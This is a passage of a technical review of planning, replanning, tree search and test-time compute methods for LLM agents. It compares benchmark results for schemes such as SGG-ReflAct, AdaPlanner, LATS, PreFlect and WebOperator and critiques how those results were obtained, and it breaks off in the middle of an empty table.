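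The argument against planning early is that the plan rests on guesses. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, points out that an agent that plans one step at a time gives up some coherence but stays closer to what it has observed.

### Fixed plans and subgoals

Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, tested two ways of using a fixed plan. In their version of Plan-and-Act, the agent writes a plan in its first thought and then carries it out. In SGG-ReflAct, a separate model call writes four subgoals before the run. At every step, the agent names its current subgoal, describes its state relative to that subgoal, and then acts. ReflAct, the method they built on, instead has the agent compare its state with the final goal.

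| Success rate (%) | No thoughts | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | ReflAct | SGG-ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o mini | 44.0 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 50.7 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4o | 53.6 | 59.2 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 64.0 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4o mini | 20.9 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 40.3 | 45.0 |
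| ScienceWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3 | 18.5 | 11.8 | 25.6 | 33.6 |

Plan-and-Act did no better than ReAct on ALFWorld and worse on ScienceWorld. With Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate there was 11.8%, lower than that of an agent that wrote no thoughts. The gap was only three tasks out of 211, too few to show that the plan did harm. With GPT-4o mini, the same kind of plan raised the ScienceWorld success rate by 15 percentage points compared with no thoughts.

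SGG-ReflAct had the highest success rate in every row. On ALFWorld, its lead over ReflAct ranged from one game with GPT-4o to 14.9 points with Llama 3.1 8B. On the 20 Jericho text adventures, it won one more game than ReflAct with each model. The 14.9-point lead also depends on the set-up. With Llama 3.1 8B, ReflAct scored 35.8% in this comparison but 60.5% in Kim and colleagues' original study, which is higher than SGG-ReflAct's 50.7%.

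To separate the effect of the plan from the effect of tracking it, Jung and Jung gave the four subgoals to a ReflAct agent without telling it to track them. With Llama 3.1 8B on ScienceWorld, this raised the success rate by 1.9 points. Telling the agent to compare its state with the current subgoal added another 6.1 points. The environment rejected 43% of the ReflAct agent's actions as impossible, compared with 30% of the SGG-ReflAct agent's. With GPT-4o mini, the two agents' rejection rates were the same.

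The plan also has to contain useful information. For melting tasks, the planner often wrote a subgoal such as changing the substance to a liquid, which only repeats the task, when the agent needed to know to apply a heat source. Across 18 melting and freezing runs, the Llama agent earned partial credit on 14 and completed none. When Jung and Jung told the planner to include the required operation, GPT-4o's success rate on such tasks rose by up to 16.7 points.

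The fixed number of subgoals caused a different problem. The planner wrote four subgoals even for questions about animals' lifespans, which need only two actions. Llama's success rate on these questions was 53.3% with the planner, compared with 66.7% with ReflAct.

### AdaPlanner: a plan with built-in checks

AdaPlanner writes its plan as a short computer program. Each part pursues one subgoal and ends with an assertion that checks whether the result matches the plan's prediction. If the check fails, the model receives an error report, rewrites the plan and resumes from the failed step without resetting the environment.

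In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to clean a lettuce and put it on the dining table. Its first plan was to find the lettuce and clean it straight away, but it wasn't holding the lettuce or standing at a sink. The assertion failed, and the report gave the agent's location, what it was holding and its last three actions. The new plan was to pick up the lettuce, go to the sink and then clean it.

When an observation matches the prediction, the program can still call the model to extract a detail from it. For example, when the plan is written, the object's name in the game could be "lettuce 1" or "lettuce 2", so the model later reads the name from the observation and passes it to the next command.

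| ALFWorld success rate (%) | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.9 | 47.8 |
| Reflexion | 88.1 (also used GPT-3.5) | 53.0 |
| AdaPlanner | 91.8 | 80.6 |

With GPT-3, AdaPlanner won five more of the 134 games than Reflexion. It did so without restarting failed games, which makes it better suited to tasks that an agent can attempt only once. But it won only 47% of the games that involved moving two objects, compared with 94% for Reflexion.

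Much of the advantage came from the program format. When Sun, Zhuang and colleagues had the model write its plans in ordinary language, the success rate on ALFWorld dropped from 81% to 46%, about the level of ReAct with GPT-3.5. The method also depends on worked examples. Without any, its success rate is zero on all six types of ALFWorld task, according to *AutoPlan* (Ouyang and Li, 2023).

### How often to replan

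An agent could avoid outdated plans by writing a new one at every step, but this has costs. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, compare the costs with the benefit. If V(c, p) is the expected future reward from history c under plan p, a new plan is worth making when

E[V(c_t, p_new) − V(c_t, p_old)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

Replanning requires the model to write more text, takes time, and can make the agent unstable. An agent that keeps replanning may switch back and forth between subgoals or undo its own work, especially if its plans are poor. The benefit of a new plan tends to grow as the old one becomes outdated, and it can rise sharply after a surprising observation.

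To test this, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 100 games of Crafter and 100 of a game about finding a route through a partly hidden network. The model planned at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never. In both games, an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or not planning at all.

They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide when to plan. In Crafter, it needed fewer games to learn than a similarly trained model that never planned, and it reached the harder goals more consistently. It could also follow plans written by a person, and using those plans it collected diamonds, which it had not managed alone.

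### PreFlect: criticising a plan before using it

*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic that reviews the plan before the first action. The critic works from a list of common planning mistakes, because a model criticising its own plan without new information would have the same problems as unaided revision.

The researchers built the list by running an agent three times on each practice question. Where some runs succeeded and others failed, a model compared them and described what had gone wrong with the plan. The researchers merged these descriptions and edited them by hand into three types of mistake: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. The agent therefore uses outside feedback from old tasks when it works on a new one.

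The agent can also replan when it stops making progress, and the critic checks each new plan. A timer forces a new plan at steps 6 and 12 if the agent hasn't made one in the preceding steps.

| GAIA success rate (%) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| With Reflexion | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| With PreFlect | 58.2 | 59.4 |

With GPT-4.1, PreFlect solved 20 more of the 165 tasks than the basic agent and cost 18% more. Its success rate was 50.3% without the list of mistakes and 51.5% without replanning, so either part alone produced less than half of the gain. The critic flagged 74% of the plans it checked as seriously flawed, but Wang, Cao and colleagues don't report how many of those warnings were right.

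In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on missing pages and irrelevant search results. At step 15 it planned to retrieve the site's banner image from an internet archive. The critic pointed out that the agent's web tool couldn't retrieve images, so the agent read the archived page's text instead, found a link to a list of symbols and answered correctly.

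The dead website was a persistent fault, so reloading it would never have worked. The agent succeeded because the failure was obvious and the information was available elsewhere.

### Futures simulated by the model

A model can also search by predicting what each action would lead to, without acting in the environment. This is safe and doesn't require a way to undo actions, but small prediction errors add up, just as an agent's mistakes do over a long run.

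More search doesn't fix bad predictions. Jung and Jung replaced SGG-ReflAct's single plan with a beam search, which builds several plans in parallel, has the model score them and keeps the best. The beam search used up to 42 model calls per task but succeeded less often than the single plan with every model in every environment. They explain that the model scored plans by how sensible they sounded, so a plan that left out the heat source could still be chosen.

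*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested planning with the 8-puzzle, whose rules are simple and fully known. A player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. Four models tried the same 50 puzzles without writing code or using other tools.

When the models had to give the whole solution in one reply, GPT-5-Thinking had the highest success rate, at 30%. It reached 68% with up to three more attempts, error messages and a hint about the length of the shortest solution. Its successful solutions averaged 49 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 21. Many failures came from illegal moves, which suggests that the models had failed to track the state of the board.

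The researchers then had a program track the board. At each turn, it showed the model the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, then applied the move the model picked, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it ran out of moves.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor at planning even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. The test isolates the choice of move, but it also removes the agent's memory. Each call started afresh and allowed only a single number as a reply, so a model couldn't pass a plan to the next turn or see which boards it had already visited. It could obey the instruction not to undo its last move and still repeat a longer cycle of moves. The result shows that these models couldn't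 solve the puzzle through a series of separate one-move decisions. It is weaker evidence about an agent that keeps its history and plan in view, as a ReAct agent normally does.

Newer models do far better at writing whole solutions. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven of them on larger four-by-four puzzles in October 2026, again without tools or feedback. Some puzzles had up to three blocked squares. Each model attempted every puzzle three times.

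| Puzzles solved (%) | Shortest solution 10–40 moves | Shortest solution 50–60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0 | 11.7 |

The strongest current models can therefore keep track of a board through dozens of moves, but their plans were still inefficient. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but Astra found it in only 27% of attempts on the 10-to-40-move puzzles, and its solutions to the 40-move puzzles were roughly 1.6 times as long as necessary.

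The puzzles were also easier than their length suggests. Cheng and Ling chose ones with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, whereas many puzzles require temporarily moving a tile away. They didn't repeat the test with one move per call, so it isn't known whether the newer models would still loop in that setting.

### LATS: trying futures in the real environment

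Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, avoids the need to predict results by carrying out the actions and seeing what happens. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use for Go. The search builds a tree in which each node is a history of actions and observations, and each branch is a possible next action. It repeats six operations:

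1. **Selection.** Starting from the beginning of the task, the program follows the most promising branches to a node that it hasn't explored further.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several actions, usually five. The environment carries out each one and returns an observation.
3. **Evaluation.** The program scores each new node.
4. **Simulation.** The agent continues along the highest-scoring branches until the run ends.
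5. **Backpropagation.** The program uses the final reward to update the average value of every node along the way.
6. **Reflection.** If the run failed, the model writes a note about it, as in Reflexion, for later runs to use.

A new node's score combines the model's own rating of the run so far, LM(s), with a self-consistency score, SC(s), which is higher for actions that the model proposed repeatedly:

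V(s) = λ × LM(s) + (1 − λ) × SC(s).

To choose which branch to follow, the program picks the node with the highest

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(p) the number of visits to the node before it, and w sets how much the search favours unexplored branches. Suppose the program has visited a node ten times, and w is 1. One branch has a value of 0.8 after eight visits and another has a value of 0.5 after two. Their UCT scores are 1.34 and 1.57, so the program tries the less explored branch next.

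The original tests ran GPT-3.5 up to 50 times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and up to 30 times on each of 50 WebShop requests.

| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | WebShop, task score | WebShop, success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 32 | 53.8 | 28 |
| ReAct, best of all runs | 38 | 59.1 | 32 |
| Reflexion | 51 | 64.2 | 35 |
| LATS | 63 | 75.9 | 38 |

LATS raised the WebShop task score by 22 points but the success rate by only 10 points, or five more successful requests. The products it found matched more of each request, but often not all of it.

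On HotpotQA, as in the Reflexion tests, the agent learned from the environment whether each answer was correct, so the 63% is closer to pass@50 than to a single-run success rate. The search still did better than simple repetition, since taking the best of 250 separate ReAct runs for each question reached only 42%. But it used about 173,000 tokens for each question it answered correctly.

LATS has to return to earlier points in a task to try other branches. Zhou, Yan and colleagues argue that this is easy for many language tasks because the program can paste the earlier text back into the prompt. This restores only the text the model sees, which is enough for HotpotQA but would not cancel an order placed in a live online shop.

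### Search when some actions are permanent

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) adapted tree search to websites, where an agent can undo some actions but not others. Scrolling or opening a menu changes only the page on the screen, while submitting a form may change the site's database. Even going back to an earlier page can fail if its content has changed.

WebOperator tries safe actions first and delays those that may be impossible to undo. It estimates the risk of each action beforehand from simple clues. For example, it treats most buttons as risky, but not those labelled "search" or "back". To return to an earlier page, it repeats the necessary steps in a separate browser tab and compares each page with a saved copy. If a page doesn't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

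After an action, the agent checks the browser's network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, it discards the old search tree and starts a new one from the current page. This stops the agent from relying on outdated pages, but the check comes too late to prevent a wrong purchase.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator succeeded on 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. For actions that can't be undone, the agent still has to rely on its judgement of what they will do.

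### When planning pays

Planning works best when the rules are stable, even if they defy common sense, because what an agent learns about them stays true. In ALFWorld, only a microwave can heat food, but GPT-4 often planned to use a toaster. Ouyang and Li had GPT-4 play batches of practice games, identify the faulty steps and rewrite a general plan for each type of task. On new heating tasks, an agent with the finished plan succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 35% for ReAct without worked examples.

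That plan did not change during a test game, so a fixed plan can work very well once it contains the right rules. Ouyang and Li had also rewritten the game's error messages to suggest why an action had failed, which made the rules easier to learn than from the original "Nothing happens".

The agent also needs to predict accurately what its actions will do. In a sliding puzzle, it can work this out from the rules. On a website, much of the relevant information is on a server the agent can't see, so a long plan involves more guesswork. The agent can get better information by trying actions, but only where it can undo them or work in a test copy. Elsewhere, it makes sense to plan only as far as the next observation that could change the plan.

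Finally, an agent needs a way to detect when its plan has stopped working. AdaPlanner uses assertions, while PreFlect looks for stalled progress and uses a timer. Assertions are the most precise, but they check the plan against what the environment reports, so a check that a shoe is waterproof will pass if the product page wrongly lists it as waterproof.

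## The schemes compared on the same tasks

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own scheme against a baseline they also set up. The set-up can matter more than the scheme. GPT-4o with ReAct, for example, scored 0% on ALFWorld in one set-up and 85% in another. A few studies test several schemes with the same model, tasks and scorer, which makes it easier to see what the gains depend on.

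### Small and large models on four games

Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, tested four open models on four SmartPlay games. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, where the number gives the size in billions of parameters. The basic agent read the game's manual, the history of the current game and the list of possible actions, and then chose an action. The researchers added up to two of three aids:

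- **Reflection.** After every action, the model compares the history with the goal and writes a short suggestion. The program erases these notes after each game, because the better slot machine in one game may be the worse one in the next.
- **Evolving rules.** After each game, the model changes one rule in a list of written tips. It keeps the change only if the next game brings a higher reward.
- **Planning.** Before every action, the model imagines up to three steps ahead, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

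The researchers tested the rules and the planning only in combination with reflection.

In the bandit game and rock paper scissors, the score is the number of good choices. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent has to move three disks to another rod without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and the score is the number of disks it moves there. In Messenger, the agent has to collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. People scored 45 in the bandit game, 43 in rock paper scissors, 3 in the Tower of Hanoi and 1 in a shorter version of Messenger.

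| Median score (lowest to highest) | Basic agent | Reflection | Reflection and rules | Reflection and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, Llama 3 8B | 40.35 (37.45 to 41.65) | 37.40 (36.40 to 38.50) | 37 (36 to 40) | 34 (30 to 35) |
| Bandit, Llama 3.3 70B | 41.70 (40.90 to 41.90) | 41.50 (41.50 to 42.80) | 44 (39 to 44) | 40 (34 to 48) |
| Rock paper scissors, Llama 3 8B | 17.15 (16.00 to 17.85) | 16.40 (15.05 to 19.80) | 26 (12 to 36) | 17 (15 to 28) |
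| Rock paper scissors, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.20 (21.55 to 25.05) | 26.80 (25.95 to 27.55) | 29 (15 to 30) | 30 (27 to 37) |
| Hanoi, Llama 3 8B | 0.20 (0.20 to 0.30) | 0.90 (0.40 to 1.00) | 0 (0 to 1) | 1 (0 to 2) |
| Hanoi, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.00 (2.00 to 2.00) | 1.00 (0.70 to 1.80) | 2 (2 to 2) | 1 (1 to 2) |
| Messenger, Llama 3 8B | −0.15 (−0.45 to −0.15) | 0.05 (−0.35 to 0.10) | 0 (−1 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) |
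| Messenger, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.10) | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.40) | 0 (−1 to 1) | −1 (−1 to 1) |

The smaller models gained most on the two harder games. With planning, the median on Hanoi rose from 0.2 to 1 disk for Llama 3 8B and from 0 to 1 for Mistral Nemo. In Messenger, DeepSeek-R1's median rose from 0.4 to 1. The largest model already moved two disks on Hanoi, and reflection cut that to one. In Messenger, planning led the same model to take detours to avoid the enemy, and it ran out of steps.

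On the bandit game, every addition lowered the median score of all three smaller models. The best strategy is to notice which machine gives more points and stay with it. Reflection instead produced advice not to pull the same machine too often, and the planner's advice was to alternate. In one game, Llama 3 8B lost a point on every pull of machine 1 and won a point on every pull of machine 2, but kept switching between them.

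Each setting had only three runs, so the lowest, median and highest scores in the table are the three results. In rock paper scissors, Mistral Nemo scored 10, 11 and 33 with planning, and 16.40, 16.50 and 19.05 with the basic agent. The planning scores vary too much across three runs to show whether planning helped.

The scores for rules and planning are also odd. Wong and colleagues describe each run's score as an average over all its games, but nearly all of these scores are whole numbers, which averages rarely are. Mistral Nemo's median in Messenger with planning is exactly 1, which would suggest it delivered the message almost every time. In a later test of what appears to be the same set-up, it delivered 7.8% of the messages. If the whole numbers are scores from single games, they would vary widely by chance, and the schemes may be less unstable than they look.

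### Better feedback from the game

The agent normally gets little feedback on its progress in Hanoi and Messenger. In Messenger, most moves earn no points. Wong and colleagues therefore gave Mistral Nemo half a point for every step towards the message or the goal, and larger bonuses for collecting and delivering the message.

| Messenger, usual rewards → denser rewards | Message collected (% of games) | Message delivered (% of games) |
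|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 7.0 → 21.5 | 7.0 → 4.0 |
| Reflection | 2.0 → 16.5 | 2.0 → 6.5 |
| Reflection and rules | 5.1 → 16.4 | 5.1 → 1.8 |
| Reflection and planning | 7.8 → 27.5 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Random moves | 5.0 → 19.0 | 5.0 → 3.0 |

They conclude that denser rewards improved the agents' learning, mainly in collecting messages rather than delivering them. This is doubtful given the last row, where the collection rate of a player that moves at random, and so can't learn from rewards, rose by 14 points, about as much as the basic agent's. The two columns are also identical in every row with the usual rewards, so collected messages may have been counted differently in the two conditions.

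The evidence of an effect was stronger when the researchers also removed the synonyms that the game uses for its objects. The planning agent then collected the message in 47% of games, compared with 12% for random moves, but it still delivered the message in only 8.5%.

On an easier, two-disk version of Hanoi, denser rewards raised the basic agent's success rate from 2% to 16% and the reflecting agent's from 20% to 30%. They made no difference for the agent with rules and lowered the planning agent's rate from 26% to 10%. Under the usual rewards, random moves solved the puzzle 32% of the time. The basic agent did far worse than chance, and most of the improvement from reflection and rules only brought it up to about chance.

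Giving the basic agent a list of the legal moves cut its share of illegal moves from 72% to 50%, while the best scheme without the list cut it only to 67%. The list provided information that the agent had failed to work out from the rules, even after reflecting on its mistakes.

Wong and colleagues had to lengthen Messenger from 4 steps to 10 before running these tests, because the goal often couldn't be reached within the original limit. An agent will fail an impossible game whatever scheme it uses, and readers can't tell from the score that the game was the cause.

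### Accuracy per token

A scheme that makes five runs should do better than one that makes a single run, so a fair comparison also has to account for the computation each uses. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, counted every token that Gemini 2.5 Flash read or wrote under five methods. The study ran each method three times on 500 HotpotQA questions, 500 FEVER claims and 1,015 GSM8K maths problems. The agents searched Wikipedia for the first two sets and used a calculator for the third.

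| Accuracy (%), tokens per question | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 38.3, 9,162 | 62.2, 3,508 | 75.7, 3,720 |
| One revision of the answer | 39.2, 12,399 | 63.7, 5,996 | 85.9, 4,752 |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4, 27,846 | 63.3, 10,752 | 79.2, 11,434 |
| Model combines three runs | 42.8, 35,398 | 66.7, 15,037 | 87.7, 13,945 |
| Reflexion, up to seven runs | 46.0, 46,567 | 78.4, 18,715 | 84.7, 5,676 |

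These methods differ from the published ones. In the revision method, the model rereads a finished run once and may change the answer but can't search again, whereas Self-Refine allows several rounds. In the fourth method, which Simhadri calls self-consistency, the model reads three runs and writes a final answer, without counting votes. On HotpotQA, voting also requires a model call to group answers that differ only in wording.

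One way to compare the schemes' efficiency is to divide the extra tokens per question by the gain in accuracy, which gives the number of extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer over ReAct. For example, voting on HotpotQA uses 18,684 extra tokens per question and gains 6.1 points, so each additional correct answer takes 18,684 / 0.061, or about 310,000 tokens.

| Extra tokens per additional correct answer | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
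|---|---|---|---|
| One revision | 360,000 | 170,000 | 10,000 |
| Vote over three runs | 310,000 | 660,000 | 220,000 |
| Model combines three runs | 600,000 | 260,000 | 85,000 |
| Reflexion | 490,000 | 94,000 | 22,000 |

Some of these costs are very uncertain because accuracy on HotpotQA and FEVER varied by two to five points between repeats, more than the one-point gains from revision on HotpotQA and voting on FEVER. But for every method, an additional correct answer clearly cost the least on maths.

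Simhadri attributes this to the kinds of mistakes the agents made. On GSM8K, they mostly made arithmetic and reasoning errors, which new attempts can avoid. On HotpotQA, they repeated searches without finding the fact they needed, or made up facts that no search had returned. New attempts often failed in the same way.

This explanation fits revision better than it fits voting. An agent rereading a maths problem has all the information it needs, while an agent rereading a failed search still lacks the fact it was looking for. But voting gained more on HotpotQA (6.1 points) than on GSM8K (3.5 points), the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

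The large gain from revision on GSM8K is surprising, because Self-Refine gained almost nothing on maths in 2023. One likely reason is that Simhadri switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning and limited each reply to 512 tokens, so the revision step let the model do reasoning it would normally have done the first time. The fourth method's result supports this explanation. It used three runs, as the vote did, but gained 8.5 points more than the vote on GSM8K, so most of its benefit probably came from the additional step of reading and reasoning.

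### When the answer key ends the search

Reflexion had the highest accuracy on HotpotQA and FEVER, but unlike the other methods, it could stop as soon as its answer was right. After each run, a program compared the answer with the reference answer, as in Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA test. Simhadri says that this overstates the accuracy and understates the cost to expect in real use, where there is no answer key.

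The help is especially large on FEVER, which has only three possible answers: supported, refuted and not enough information. The agent retries only after a wrong answer, so each retry starts with one more answer ruled out. Suppose an agent starts with ReAct's 62.2% accuracy and picks one of the remaining answers at random after each failure. It would be right 81% of the time by its second try and 100% by its third, without looking at any more evidence. Reflexion reached 78.4% with up to seven tries.

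It did worse than guessing because the agent often stuck to the same answer. Simhadri examined the most expensive quarter of the runs in one repeat. On FEVER, 97 of these 125 runs failed, and in 84 of the failures the agent was stuck on one answer. On HotpotQA, it was stuck in 78 of 117 failures. A simple program assigned these labels, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest systematic errors that persisted even after the agent had evidence against them.

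In that repeat, Reflexion solved 40 FEVER claims and 11 HotpotQA questions that no other method solved, but it also had more tries than any other method. Most of the expensive runs failed, partly because of how the test is designed: the loop ends as soon as an answer is right and otherwise continues for up to seven tries.

The FEVER results are also inconsistent. For the same repeat, the paper's appendix lists 381 of the 500 claims as solved with revision, 379 with voting and 378 with the combined answer, or about 76% each. In the main results, these methods average 63% to 67%, and their scores vary too little between repeats for any single repeat to have reached 76%. If the appendix is right, voting gained about 12 points on FEVER in that repeat, and the conclusion that it is poor value there would not hold.

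### Making each run longer

An agent can also use a larger budget to work longer on a single run. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this on General AgentBench, a set of 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. The tasks cover web search, coding, reasoning over long documents and tool use. Every agent has the same 301 tools for every task and must work out which are relevant. This alone lowered most models' scores by 10% to 30% compared with giving them only each task's own tools.

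The researchers set a token budget for the accumulated text of each run and didn't let the agent stop before reaching it. Whenever the agent tried to finish early, they prompted it to check its reasoning, consider other approaches and look for missing information. The agent started each task from scratch at every budget.

| Accuracy (%) by budget, in tokens | 64,000 | 80,000 | 96,000 | 112,000 | 128,000 |
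|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, search | 5.1 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 13.9 | 23.1 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tool use | 36.2 | 39.7 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coding | 17.7 | 20.8 | 22.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool use | 48.9 | 33.8 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 30.3 |

Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though Gemini's accuracy on tool use fell from the start. To decide where a plateau begins, Li and colleagues take the average change per task between each budget k and the next, d_k, and calculate a lower bound for the true change,

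C_k = d_k − z × σ_k × √((N − n) / (N − 1)).

Here σ_k is the standard error of the average change, z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, N is the number of tasks in the full benchmarks and n is the number tested. If C_k is above zero, the larger budget very probably helped. The plateau begins at the budget reached by the last step with C_k above zero, which is 112,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B on search. A plateau can also mean that the sample was too small to detect a further gain.

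The researchers attribute the declines partly to the growing history, which they think interferes with earlier correct reasoning. Chance also contributes, because a new run can fail on a task that a shorter run happened to solve.

The rule against stopping is probably another cause. An agent that already has the right answer can gain nothing by continuing and may replace it with a wrong one, which is the same risk as in unaided revision. The results show that forcing an agent to continue can do harm, but not that a larger budget would hurt an agent that could stop when it was finished.

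Outside feedback reduced the decline in performance but did not prevent it. In another experiment, the agents received test results and error messages from their latest attempt before continuing. Qwen3-235B's coding accuracy peaked at 28.0% and ended at 23.1% with this feedback, compared with 27.7% and 18.4% without it. Gemini's tool-use score still fell from 50.4% to 38.7%.

Reflecting more often didn't help in another study either. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 attempt 165 GAIA research tasks. It succeeded on 55.8% without reflection and 55.2% when it reflected at every step. They also had a model score each step from 0 to 10 and let the agent reflect only after a low score. The success rate fell to 53.3% with a cut-off of 8 and 52.1% with a cut-off of 5, but rose to 56.4% with a cut-off of 2. They conclude that the timing of reflection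 matters, but the best result is only one more completed task than without reflection.

### Making more runs and choosing one

Li and colleagues also had five models make up to four separate runs per task. Averaged across models and task types, the chance that at least one run succeeded rose from 31.6% with one run to 46.2% with four. To benefit from this, an agent has to know which run to submit.

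The paper compares several ways of choosing among runs, but only one is a clean test. In that method, the model compares two of its own runs, keeps the better one, compares it with the next run, and so on.

The "majority vote" on coding and customer service tasks counts how many runs passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which an agent could not do in practice. In another method, the model judges each run separately as right or wrong. The score measures how often it recognises correct runs, so the method never chooses a run.

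Even the gain from voting on search tasks is doubtful. If two runs disagree, the rule takes the first answer, so a vote over two runs can't improve on the first run. Yet the reported accuracy rose for all five models. A model grouped the answers and may have judged them as well as counting them.

The results for the pairwise comparison, averaged over the five models, were as follows. The last column is the share of the possible gain that the choice achieved,

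(accuracy of the chosen run − accuracy of one run) / (pass@k − accuracy of one run).

| Four runs per task | One run (%) | Chosen run (%) | pass@4 (%) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 49% |
| Coding | 16.8 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 64% |
| Reasoning | 38.0 | 42.7 | 58.7 | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 0% |

Li and colleagues call the missing part the verification gap, and it was largest on tool use. DeepSeek-V3.2's pass@4 on those tasks was 80.9%, but the runs it chose succeeded only 56.0% of the time, less often than its single runs (60.1%). To save space, the researchers showed the judge only each tool's name, its parameters and a description of about 50 characters, which may have made it harder to tell whether a run had used the tools correctly.

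The researchers also tried GPT-5 as an outside judge, and it usually did worse than the models did when judging their own runs. They suggest that models are better at judging reasoning similar to their own. But GPT-5 judged each run only as right or wrong, so this result reflects how often it rejected correct runs, not how well it would choose between runs. On tool use, Gemini's single runs succeeded 52.7% of the time, but the score with GPT-5 as judge was 18%. Any method that had to submit a run would have scored 52.7%, because there was only one to choose.

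Pass@k kept rising for Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with up to 16 runs per task on coding and tool use, and the gap remained.

### Do the studies disagree?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that additional runs significantly improve an agent's performance, while Li and colleagues conclude that neither longer runs nor more runs bring consistent gains. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 attempted each GAIA task four times and a model chose the best answer. The success rate rose from 55.8% to 63.0%, a gain of 12 tasks.

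On similar tasks, though, the numbers agree quite well. On GAIA, which consists largely of web research, GPT-4.1's pass@4 was 69.1%, so choosing among its attempts achieved 54% of the possible gain. Li and colleagues' models achieved 49% on search tasks. The papers differ in whether they emphasise the gain achieved or the gain missed. The more important difference is that General AgentBench also includes reasoning and tool-use tasks, on which the models chose badly.

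The method of choosing among answers also affects accuracy. On GAIA, a plain vote over four runs reached 56.8%, hardly better than one run and consistent with Mehta's small gains on HotpotQA. Scoring each answer separately reached 59.4%. Showing the judge all four answers together produced the 63.0%, as this let it compare them and pick a correct answer that only one run had found.

Choosing among whole runs also worked better than choosing as the agent went along. When a model picked the best of four proposals at every step, the success rate was 58.8%, and two forms of tree search reached 57.0% and 55.8%. Zhu and colleagues point out that the searches depend on accurate judgements of unfinished runs. If the judge wrongly rejects a promising start, the search can't recover it. Judgements of finished runs can take into account how each one turned out.

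*SWE-World* (2026) isolates the judge's effect by applying different judges to runs from the same agent. The 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one run. With eight runs to choose from, two existing judge models raised this to 59.4% and 59.6%, and a new judge, trained to predict a detailed test report for each repair, raised it to 68.2%. The older judges had therefore missed many correct repairs among the runs. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also concludes, for agents that make a second attempt, that most of the remaining room for improvement is in choosing between attempts rather than producing better ones.

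### A late-2026 model as its own judge

The models in these comparisons are now old, but a newer one gave similar results. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from October, describes tests in which NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super ran each task several times, then judged its own runs. It used Kwok and colleagues' method of averaging over 20 possible grades. The model compared the runs in pairs, grading how well they followed the instructions, whether the output suggested that the run had succeeded and whether any errors remained. It graded each pair twice, once in each order, so that the order wouldn't affect the result.

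| Benchmark | Runs | One run (%) | Chosen run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
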